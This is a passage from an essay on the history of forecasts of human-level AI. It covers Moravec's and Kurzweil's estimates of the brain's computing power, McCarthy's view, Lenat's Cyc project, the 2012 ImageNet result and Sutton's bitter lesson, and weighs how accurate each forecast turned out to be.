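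According to Moravec, whose account Muehlhauser repeats, McCarthy founded the Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1972 his estimate was five to 500 years. He thought the field needed at least one stroke of genius. If one was enough, human-level AI might follow within a few years, but it might take many discoveries in succession, and nobody had yet identified all the main problems. In 1987 he pointed out that genetics had taken a century to get from Mendel to the genetic code.

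McCarthy's joke about needing 1.7 Einsteins has several versions. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, adds two Maxwells and five Faradays, while Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, remembered it as two Newtons and three Einsteins. In undated slides, McCarthy denied that AI has an equivalent of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

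### From the retina to the brain

Moravec later replaced his first estimates with a more careful one. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the best understood parts of the nervous system, and robot builders had written programs that did a similar job. Moravec gave the calculation in his 1998 paper. The optic nerve has a million fibres, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

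1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain would take

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

The figure in the first line could be somewhat too low, because biologists have since found more than thirty types of output cell in the mouse retina, and these signal more than edges and movement. The size ratio is also rough. A retina one centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, the upper limit of his description, has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is only 30,000 times as large. Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* quotes a later version that uses weights instead and gives a ratio of 75,000. None of this changes the date by more than a few years.

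A more important assumption is that the rest of the brain computes as much per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec's own figures give the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons instead of volume therefore lowers his estimate to 1 million MIPS. Anders Sandberg made this comparison in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), but wrongly concluded from it that Moravec's estimate was too low. Sandberg also made a separate estimate of 10 billion MIPS by counting 10^14 links between small columns of cells in the cortex, each carrying 100 signals a second, and allowing one instruction per signal.

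Moravec defended using volume by arguing that one large neuron uses as much of the body's resources as two small ones, so evolution should favor getting as much computation as possible from each unit of volume. This is a reason to prefer volume to a count of neurons, but it does not show that the retina is typical. He admitted that the retina might compute more or less densely than the rest of the brain because it has to be thin and transparent. The three methods give estimates from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS. At one doubling every 18 months, computing power would take about 20 years to grow by this factor of 10,000.

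The calculation also assumes that very efficient programs are available. It allows 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate one. His figure was for programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together. Robot builders had such a program for the retina, but nobody had one for most of the rest of the brain. So even the hardware estimate relied on the kind of knowledge McCarthy thought was missing.

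Moravec checked his result against chess. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, and a three-thousandth might have seemed just as plausible. In 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level score. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Better programming had made up the difference, which supports McCarthy's side of the argument.

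### How Moravec's dates changed

Moravec reviewed his own forecasts in 2004. The table combines that review with the dates he published at the time and one later revision.

| Written | Brain's speed (operations a second) | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1976–78 | A million PDP-10s, or nearly 10^12 | $1 million of processors | About 1986–88 |
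| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort spent on weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 home computer | The 2020s |
| 2009 | – | A home computer | 2029–2039 |

The review leaves out Moravec's boldest forecast, the million-dollar version of 1976. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that did over 10 trillion operations a second and cost about six million dollars. At that price a million dollars bought about 1.7 trillion operations a second, so the price Moravec had expected for 1986 arrived about 18 years late.

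Most of the later movement in his forecast came from a change of target. Between 1976 and 1998 he raised his estimate of the brain's computing speed a hundredfold and cut the price of the computer that had to match it a thousandfold. Together these changes require 16.6 more doublings, or 25 years at 18 months each. He lowered the price because he thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to do the work of one person, so machines like people would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

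The 1998 date follows fairly directly from the trend. AI programs then had about 500 MIPS, and reaching 100 million takes 17.6 doublings. If power doubled every year, as it was doing in the late 1990s, they would get there in about 2016, and if it doubled every 18 months, in about 2024. Grace (2015) found that recent hardware prices were in line with Moravec's earlier estimates, and knew of no evidence for the slowdown on which he based his 2009 revision.

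These dates are mostly for hardware, but Moravec did not always distinguish between when the hardware would arrive and when machines would match people. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he predicted human equivalence in 2028. In 1998 he compared computers to a flood that had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess. He expected it to cover the highest peaks, including hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half century.

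### The exchange with Hanson

Moravec also used computing power to explain why the field had made so little progress. From 1960 to 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. As prices fell, laboratories bought cheaper machines for more people. They paid about a million dollars for 1 MIPS in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 a few years later. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and machines began to read print, transcribe speech and drive long distances. If this is right, the failures of those thirty years are poor evidence against his forecast, because AI researchers did not have enough computing power.

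In the peer commentary, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI progressed. If it was the typical researcher's, firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers could speed up AI. If it was the best machine any researcher had, Moravec needed to say what that machine was, and Hanson believed some groups had used far more than 1 MIPS before 1990.

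Moravec replied that AI researchers had never been able to afford a real supercomputer. The special machines that a few laboratories did receive were awkward to program. During a 1992 sabbatical he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of one with 4,096 processors, while his desktop computer reached 20. Giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have increased the computing power of each of them a hundredfold, an advantage of about seven years, but he thought the political backlash would have cut funding by 90%.

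He then wrote out a simple model in which a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each have a computer that costs the same. The computers start at 100 MIPS and double in power every year at no extra cost. In year 20 they reach 100 million MIPS, and the researchers achieve full AI. Ten researchers with $10 million computers would have enough power by year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He concluded that progress needs both computers and people to try things on them. Hanson answered that the model still left out how many trials AI needed and how that number depended on machines and staff. He pointed out that if extra workers were always equally useful, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

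Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of fields. Programs for chess, vision and speech had improved with faster computers, but many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they seemed to depend on computing power. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Success in chess, vision and speech is weak evidence about those problems. Moravec replied that these researchers had made a giant mistake by copying only the conscious surface of thought. He said full intelligence needed trillions of operations a second and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether faster hardware would supply that knowledge.

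Moravec did not answer that directly, but he allowed that "other bottlenecks would come to the fore" if a few researchers suddenly received computing power of 100 trillion operations a second, his own estimate for the brain. He was conceding that a computer as powerful as a brain would not by itself produce AI, and he was relying on such computers to arrive slowly enough for programmers to keep up.

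### Vinge and Bostrom

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, also relied largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He argued in 1993 that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. But he mentioned that some researchers suspected single neurons do far more than most people believed. If they were right, the computers of the day fell short of the brain by up to ten orders of magnitude. The thirty years ended in 2023 without such a machine, but the period from 2005 to 2030 has not yet ended.

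In 1998 Bostrom estimated that the human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. He took the lower figure from Moravec's work on the retina, and got the higher one by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. He expected the fastest computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024, and both forecasts were right. He expected the software to come from neuroscience, once researchers had learned enough about how the brain is organised to copy the way it learns.

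### When the computers arrived

In 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 operations a second, Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. He had written in 1998 that the supercomputers of a decade later would be more than powerful enough. Human-level AI did not follow, but this was not a fair test of what AI researchers could have done with the machine, because it belonged to a weapons laboratory that used it for physics, as Moravec had predicted.

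Home computers reached the same speed in the mid-2020s, if one counts the graphics card. Nvidia's RTX 5090, on sale from January 2025, does about 10^14 arithmetic operations a second and lists for $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. An ordinary processor is still far slower, and a graphics card reaches full speed only on work that divides into many similar pieces. With that qualification, the 1998 hardware forecast was very good.

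Moravec did not foresee the role of graphics chips. When a reader of his 1998 paper suggested adding specialised hardware to ordinary computers, Moravec mentioned graphics hardware as an example but thought its advantage might be "fleeting". He was also wrong about who would pay. He told another reader that a supercomputer for AI would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that nobody saw enough need for it, but in the 2020s companies spent far more than that. They could justify it because a trained program can serve millions of people at once, so comparing its cost with a single worker's wage is irrelevant. Moravec had the same idea in the 1998 paper, where he expected big computers at the factory to learn from large sets of examples and pass the results to many smaller robots.

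A home computer with a new graphics card is not an AGI and cannot make itself into one. The leading AI systems of 2026 run on many such chips and got their abilities from training on far larger machines.

### Image recognition in 2012

The best test of the dispute is vision, the subject that started it. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, entered a neural network in an annual contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and theirs missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the next best entry. Within a few years nearly everyone in the field had switched to neural networks.

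Their basic method was more than twenty years old. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between the units determine its output. A procedure called backpropagation, well known since 1986, works out how a small change in each connection's strength would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the strengths slightly to reduce it. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories used it to train a network, with connections arranged to suit images, to read handwritten digits from envelopes. The Toronto network had a similar design but was much larger.

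| | 1989 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7,291 digits | 1.2 million photographs |
| Adjustable connections | About 10,000 | About 60 million |
| Computer | One workstation | Two graphics chips for games |
| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days |

The two graphics chips together did at most about 3 × 10^12 operations a second, so the training took up to 1.5 × 10^18 operations. This would have taken about 48,000 years at 1 MIPS and about 95 years at the 500 MIPS of 1998. The method clearly had to wait for hardware, which supports McCarthy's critics.

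The network also had to wait for a large collection of labelled photographs. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began assembling one, called ImageNet, in 2007. They took the pictures from the internet and paid tens of thousands of people online to check the labels. Nobody could have done this in 1989, when there were few digital photographs and no web to find them on. A faster computer would not have made up for the lack of photographs, since a network with 60 million connections can simply memorise a few thousand images.

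The Toronto group also needed some new ideas. They used a simpler kind of unit that trains several times faster, and they switched off random units during training so that the network could not rely on any one of them. In 2022 the researcher Andrej Karpathy repeated the 1989 experiment on a laptop, and training took about 90 seconds instead of three days, a speedup of about 3,000 times. Using the same images, he then cut the errors by about 60% with techniques invented since 1989. New ideas therefore improved even the small network, though by much less than the gain in speed. Krizhevsky and his colleagues expected their own results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are graphics chips).

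### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who helped found the study of learning from rewards, drew a general conclusion from such cases in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that researchers keep trying to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but the improvement levels off. General methods that can use more and more computing power, he argued, eventually do much better. He named search and learning as two such methods and gave chess, Go, speech recognition and vision as examples. He called the lesson bitter because researchers had preferred the approach that lost.

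The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected within days that people had merely moved their ingenuity elsewhere. Image networks do well partly because their designers build in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left of the picture. People also chose the networks' structure and labelled the photographs. In his view, these supposedly general methods contain a great deal of human knowledge once all the human work is counted.

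A 2020 experiment tested the point about the cat. Researchers at Google trained an image network with very little of this built-in structure. It did worse than the usual networks when trained on the 1.2 million photographs, but as well or better when trained on 300 million. Human knowledge was therefore useful when data and computing were short, and mostly dispensable when they were plentiful, as Sutton had said. But Brooks was right that the data took effort to obtain, and Sutton's essay hardly mentions data.

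Hanson's complaint about Moravec's examples applies to Sutton's too. All four of Sutton's examples come from subjects in which a program can search through possibilities or learn from a huge supply of data. Hanson doubted that faster hardware would help programs acquire general knowledge, but language models have since acquired it from text, which weakens his complaint. Many other subjects, such as running a company for ten years, have no comparable supply of data. And even if Sutton is right about which methods win in the end, he doesn't say when they will.

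### Running a program and finding one

Moravec and McCarthy were partly talking about different amounts of computing power. Running an intelligent program takes a certain amount, and finding that program usually takes much more.

McCarthy had a better case about the computing power needed to run a program than the history of the field suggests. Once trained, the network of 2012 needs about 1.4 billion operations to label a photograph. A PDP-10 could have done this in roughly half an hour, or a few hours if each operation took several instructions. It would have had to read the network's connections from disks because they would not have fitted into its memory. Labelling a photograph is a small part of human vision, but no program in 1976 could do anything like it, so existing computers could have run a far better program than anybody had.

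Finding that program took 1.5 × 10^18 operations, even with the method already known. McCarthy did not account for this kind of computation when he claimed that existing computers might be enough. He was thinking of programs that people write after they understand a problem, and finding those takes mostly human thought. Moravec understood the value of trial and error on fast machines, but he too based his dates on the computing power needed to run a program rather than to find it.

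The same difference appears in language models. LLaMa-3.1-405B needs 8 × 10^11 operations per word, so a machine with Moravec's 10^14 operations a second could in principle produce over a hundred words a second, much faster than anyone talks. His figure looks good as an estimate of what it takes to hold a conversation, and Joseph Carlsmith's best guess, after a much longer study of the brain in 2020, was only ten times higher. But training the model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would take that machine about 12,000 years. Forecasters who date AGI by when a computer can run it will be too early if the program can only be found by training.

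McCarthy was right that the ideas of 1976 were not enough. Backpropagation was not yet in use for neural networks, and the network design behind today's language models dates from 2017. He was also right not to give a narrow range of dates. But he expected the missing ideas to be theories of how intelligence works. The ideas that succeeded were mostly ways of getting a network to learn from more data on faster machines, and researchers found them largely by experiment. Moravec was right that such experiments needed far more computing power, and by 1998 he was correctly predicting when it would arrive.

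McCarthy's concession about the shortest path has held up better than either man's main claim. The two graphics chips of 2012 were about three million times as fast as a PDP-10.

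## Attempts to write down common-sense knowledge, from 1981

The third bottleneck, too little knowledge of how people think, can mean that researchers do not know how the mind works, for example how people store memories or decide what to think about next. It can also mean that programs do not contain what people know about the world, for example that water flows downhill. These shortages are largely separate, since even a complete list of such facts would not explain how people remember them.

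McCarthy had mostly blamed a lack of good ideas about intelligence. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, instead blamed missing facts, and he spent nearly forty years directing people who wrote them down. Lenat said in *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge* that understanding human cognition was not his goal.

### Expert systems

Lenat's diagnosis came partly from the success of expert systems. One of the earliest, Dendral, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, described how it handled the formula C20H43N. If chemistry is ignored, the atoms can join in 42,867,912 ways. Rules about how many bonds each atom forms reduced this to 14,715,814. Rules for reading a mass spectrometer, plus some basic chemistry, left 1,074,648, and rules for reading another instrument left one. Matching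 this reduction with faster hardware would have required about 43 million processors. But the last step, which made the largest proportional reduction, used an extra measurement as well as extra rules, so the example exaggerates what knowledge achieved alone.

Expert systems made money. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, a program that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and DuPont had 100 systems in use. But expert systems failed abruptly outside their subjects. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later account of Lenat's project, gives the kind of rule such a program lacks: "Inanimate objects don't get diseases".

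Lenat had run into a similar limit with his programs AM and Eurisko, which used rules of thumb to look for new concepts. AM started with about 100 simple ideas in mathematics. Both programs made discoveries and then stopped finding new ones. Lenat had expected computing time to limit Eurisko, which ran for several thousand hours, but he decided that it had stopped making discoveries because it had too little knowledge to learn more.

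### Cyc and its timetable

In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense in a form a computer could reason with. It began at MCC, an American research consortium formed in response to the Fifth Generation project, the Japanese government's plan to build intelligent computers.

Lenat's team worked through a one-volume encyclopaedia, but they mainly wanted what its writers had left out because every reader knew it. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) gives this example: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. To infer this, a program needs rules stating, for example, that people live for a single continuous period and that news of famous people reaches their rivals.

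Bar-Hillel had called giving a machine an encyclopaedia chimerical because people know indefinitely many facts. Lenat answered that a few general rules can replace many facts. For example, it would take about 50 million statements to distinguish every pair among 10,000 kinds of living thing, such as a moose and a mouse. Cyc's staff instead entered the biologists' classification and one rule, that two groups share no members unless one contains the other.

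Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that about a million frames would cover nearly everything people know. A frame is a record of one concept and its properties. One of their estimates, from Minsky, assumed that a person forms four lasting memories an hour from birth to the age of 21:

4 × 200,000 hours = 800,000 memories.

They expected to spend about ten years writing the frames by hand. Cyc would then know enough to learn faster by reading, and after about ten more years, around 2004 if counted from 1984, it would have "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge". After that, it would have to make its own discoveries. They were least confident about this timetable, and claimed only "suggestive evidence" that the programme might be possible before 2000.

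They did not call the result AGI, but they proposed that "Knowledge is All There Is", meaning that intelligence requires no sophisticated method of reasoning that researchers had yet to discover. This hypothesis served as the nothing-else premise. If it was right, a system with as much knowledge as a person would be about as intelligent, and their timetable was in effect a forecast of AGI.

### How Cyc draws an inference

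Cyc's staff write each rule in a logical language called CycL. "People love their children", for example, becomes a statement that for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, showed how a program can use such rules to decide whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling:

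1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the person loves her.
2. A first step is a significant accomplishment, so she has accomplished something significant.
3. People who see an event know who did what, so the person knows she has done it.
4. People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

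The program starts by assuming that the person is not smiling, and combines this with the other statements until it reaches a contradiction. It can print its chain of reasoning when somebody asks why.

The rules are only usually true, so the result is an argument, not a proof. If each of six rules holds 95% of the time and their exceptions are independent, the conclusion is reliable about 74% of the time. Lenat and Marcus wrote that Cyc often produced arguments of a hundred steps. At 95% a step, such an argument would almost always fail. To be 90% reliable, it would need each step to hold about 99.9% of the time. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and prefers the more specific ones. In the paper's example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, so Cyc would conclude that Fred from Vitoria speaks Basque.

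Speed was a greater difficulty, because the general method for drawing conclusions from any set of CycL statements is extremely slow. Cyc's programmers added more than 1,100 specialised methods, such as one for chains of locations (Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States) and one for balancing chemical equations. Lenat disclosed in 2023 that they had turned the general method off about ten years earlier, after finding that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out.

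This counts against the hypothesis that knowledge is all there is, because much of the work went into methods of reasoning. Lenat could reply that a method is itself a piece of knowledge, as he and Feigenbaum had said in 1987, but then hardly anything could prove the hypothesis wrong, because every missing method would count as missing knowledge.

### What Lenat's team built

Lenat moved the project to his own company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s. The table compares his early estimates with what he and others later reported.

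| | Estimate in 1985 | Estimate in 1987 | Reported by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | 30,000 encyclopaedia articles and the common sense behind them | Under 1 million frames | About 30 million assertions |
| Labour | About 150 person-years | About 200 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | – | $50 million | $200 million |
| Time | About 10 years | About 10 years | About 40 years |

The last column follows Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history of the project. Lenat and Marcus also put the labour at 2,000 person-years, and the size at "tens of millions" of assertions. Outsiders can hardly check these figures, because Cycorp kept most of its work private. A frame can hold many assertions, so the early estimate of size may have been roughly right, but the early estimate of labour was too low by a factor of ten. Turing's 1950 figure of 3,000 person-years, for a different program, was much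 closer to 2,000.

Cyc had practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc had spotted a possible case of insider dealing after finding from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. In a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for chains of cause and effect that might explain why a mutation and a disease occurred together. These chains led to further predictions, such as about a patient's vitamin D, which researchers could check against records. Both uses relied on common sense or long chains of reasoning, but they were a long way from general intelligence, and Liu found no evidence of it.

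### Why Cyc did not learn mainly by reading

Somebody has to turn a sentence into exact logic before adding it to Cyc, and ordinary sentences are rarely exact. Lenat and his colleagues found six possible meanings in "Grebes have small wings". The wings might be small in centimetres, for example, or small compared with those of other water birds. In the encyclopaedia, the sentence meant that grebes' wings are smaller relative to their bodies than is typical of water birds. A program that reads by itself has to choose between meanings like these in nearly every sentence.

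Lenat expected the growing store of facts to make the choices easier. In 1985 each new article required dozens of new common-sense frames, and he guessed that after a few thousand articles, every ten more would require only one new frame. Cyc would then have most of the knowledge it needed in order to read. But in 2023, when Cyc had tens of millions of assertions, he and Marcus wrote that its knowledge was often "not deep and broad enough" and its understanding of language often not good enough. People still checked every new rule by hand. Hiring more of them did not help, because larger teams generally got less done in total.

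There are at least two explanations. Cyc may have needed far more facts than Lenat thought, or reading may depend on something besides facts, such as a sense of which meanings writers usually intend. The second explanation is probably a large part of the answer, because language models later handled ambiguous sentences well.

### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's government announced the ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1981. Its planners also wanted computers to reason logically from stored knowledge, but they put much more effort into hardware. They aimed for a machine whose many parallel processors would make 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, and they hoped people would be able to talk to it in ordinary language.

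By 1992 the engineers had built several experimental machines, the largest with hundreds of processors. They had roughly reached the low end of their speed target, but they had no program that could hold an ordinary conversation. The machines did not sell, partly because ordinary computers had improved quickly. The government gave the software away after spending about $400 million.

Lenat and Feigenbaum had doubted in 1987 that parallel machines would help much with difficult tasks. They wrote that a million people could not find a cure for cancer in a fifth of a second, because experiments take months and the results determine what to try next. The Japanese result fits their view, but it is weak evidence about computing power in general, because 100 million inferences a second is only 10^10 instructions a second if an inference takes about 100 instructions. That is a ten-thousandth of Moravec's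 1998 figure for the brain.

Muehlhauser concluded that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about useful programs for narrow tasks, although people often cite the Fifth Generation and the expert-system boom as a second wave of failed promises about AGI. In a collection of published forecasts, he found only three from 1971 to 1992 that concerned HLMI or something like it. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three relied on hardware trends. The collection omits Lenat and Feigenbaum's timetable, but adding it would do little to support the idea of a wave. Senior researchers were also warning against exaggeration, and they introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984, during the boom.

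### What language models show

Lenat and Feigenbaum listed hopes for a simpler route to intelligence, including "If only our neural net were big enough." They replied that the world was not like that. Large neural networks trained on text have since acquired much of the common sense that Cyc's staff were writing down.

Lenat doubted this because people rarely write down what everyone knows. Hardly anybody writes that cats can breathe, or that people believe they can. But text also contains indirect evidence of such knowledge, which Cyc's own staff relied on. They compared sentences such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" with the same sentence about a wet roof. Readers know that "its" refers to the horse in the first and the barn in the second, so the staff recorded that horses have heads and barns have roofs. A language model learns by predicting the next word,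 and the same knowledge improves its predictions. By 2019 one model got about 90% right on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of similar puzzles designed to test common sense, on which guessing gets 50%.

Lenat was right that programs lacked common-sense knowledge and needed a great deal of it, but wrong that people had to write it down first. His warning that a program that knows little will not learn "a lot quickly" was partly right, since language models start with almost no facts and need enormous amounts of text. Computing power made that slow way of learning practical, which Lenat had not expected.

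The claim that knowledge is all there is has done worse. By 2023, about twenty years later than Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected, GPT-4 could recall facts from more subjects than any person. But it still made mistakes in long tasks and did not keep learning from its work, and few people called it AGI.

### The case for explicit knowledge since 2023

Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 2023, a month before Lenat died, that language models still need to be paired with a system like Cyc. ChatGPT had answered them that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. They proposed using Cyc to check a model's answers and generate millions of obvious truths to train it on, and using the model to translate English into CycL. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris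 on a certain date, its translation made the date the thing that touched the object.

Single mistakes of this kind are poor evidence about later models, which often get the same questions right. Marcus anticipated this in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* and said that other mistakes "of a similar flavor" would inevitably appear. He is probably right, but people make mistakes too, so the important questions are how often the models make them and whether that rate is falling.

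Their argument about explanations is stronger. Cyc can list the rules behind an answer and where each came from, whereas the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. This matters in medicine, for example, where a doctor may need to check each step. It is a reason to want explicit reasoning in some trustworthy systems, but it does not show that AGI requires it.

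Some later work supports combining the two approaches. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof paired a language model with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People wrote Lean's rules and definitions by hand, but these are about mathematics, which is much easier to state exactly than what people know about horses and barns.

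*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) accepts Lenat and Marcus's criticism of language models, but objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex. It says Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp, possibly because the system is closed. But Ken Forbus, an AI researcher whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades, told Marcus that Cyc was the first demonstration that symbolic methods could capture "significant portions of commonsense".

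## Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 and progress in brain science

Lenat's staff wrote down what people know and did not study how the brain works. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built reading machines for blind people and early speech recognition programs, wanted to derive the software of intelligence from the brain. He argued that all three bottlenecks were ending together. Computers would soon be cheap enough, scanners would soon show how the brain works, and the brain's design was simpler than it looked. He made this case in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and at greater length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and in both he expected computers to pass the Turing test by 2029.

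Kurzweil's idea of human-level intelligence included musical and artistic talent, moving around in the world, and responding well to other people's emotions. A typed conversation tests only some of this, so a machine could pass his test without meeting his definition.

Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029 from about 2020, the forecast he gave in 1990, according to History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*. He also made a separate, more famous forecast that what he called the Singularity would come in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

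### From the price of computing to 2029

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by scaling up from parts of it that engineers had imitated in software. He used Moravec's figure for the retina and two others.

| Part imitated | Operations a second | Scaled up by | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 10^9 | 75,000 (weight) | About 10^14 |
| Regions that locate sounds | 10^11 | 1,000 (neurons) | About 10^14 |
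| 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum | 10^8 | 10 million (neurons) | About 10^15 |

He then chose 10^16 to be cautious. He thought that copying a particular person's memories and personality might take 10^19, because it would mean simulating individual neurons in detail.

The three results are close, but each program does only the job that researchers had recognised in that piece of tissue, and the tissue may do others. If the neurons that locate sounds also help to recognise voices, the program does only part of their work and the estimate for the whole brain is too low.

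In 2005 a $1,000 computer did a little over 10^9 operations a second. Kurzweil expected one to reach 10^16 by 2025, which requires 23 doublings in 20 years, or about one every ten months. He thought the doubling time would keep getting shorter because cheaper computing attracts more investment. By counting specialised chips and the idle time of other computers on the internet, he moved the date from 2025 to about 2020. He added about a decade for the software, which gives 2029 or 2030.

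Kurzweil did not think errors in his estimate for the brain mattered much. He reckoned that the Singularity would come only eight years later if the estimate was a thousand times too low, and only 21 years later if it was a billion times too low.

Unlike Moravec, Kurzweil gave a separate timetable for software. He wrote that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. In 2005 researchers had modeled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He claimed that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and expected a detailed understanding of every region within two decades. Eventually, he thought, robots the size of blood cells would scan the brain from inside its capillaries. In his view, engineers would work out what each region does, write a program that does the same, and improve it, without having to copy every connection.

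So his argument has two date premises, one for computers and one for brain science, and the forecast could fail on either.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was fairly accurate for supercomputers. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 operations a second in 2011, about when he expected a supercomputer to do so. Home computers are behind his schedule. The graphics card that met Moravec's target in 2025 is a hundred times too slow for Kurzweil's at ordinary precision, though Nvidia's most favourable count, which uses very low-precision numbers, puts it at about a third of 10^16. At the growth rate Kurzweil assumed, a hundredfold shortfall amounts to a delay of five or six years.

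### McDermott and Goertzel

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books called Kurzweil's 1999 book an extended reflection on Moore's Law. That description fits his 2005 book less well, because much of it is about the brain. The later criticism was mostly about software.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, published a critique called *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). Among other things, he attacked the idea that AI would reach a singularity by repeatedly improving itself. Goertzel replied in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007) and found these arguments "wanting".

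The matter was hard to settle because self-improvement can either level off or keep compounding, and in 2007 nobody had data on which was more likely. If a machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on, the improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. If each generation is instead 10% better than the last, ability doubles about every seven generations. The dispute affects Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 much more than his forecast for 2029, because he expected people to build the first human-level machine.

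Goertzel's other point does affect the 2029 forecast. He thought Kurzweil had given a very good description of one plausible future, in which human-level AI first arrives by emulating the human brain. But he thought it might arrive earlier through programs that are not much like people and learn by acting in virtual worlds. In a talk the same year, Goertzel (2007) said it was much easier to predict what will happen than when, and noted that even Microsoft could not tell how long its next version of Windows would take. The systems that came closest to human-level AI were indeed not copies of the brain, but they learned mostly from text rather than by acting in virtual worlds.

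### The complexity brake

In 2011, Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and had funded a large brain research institute, criticized the 2045 forecast in an article with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that getting the software requires understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these likely by 2045.

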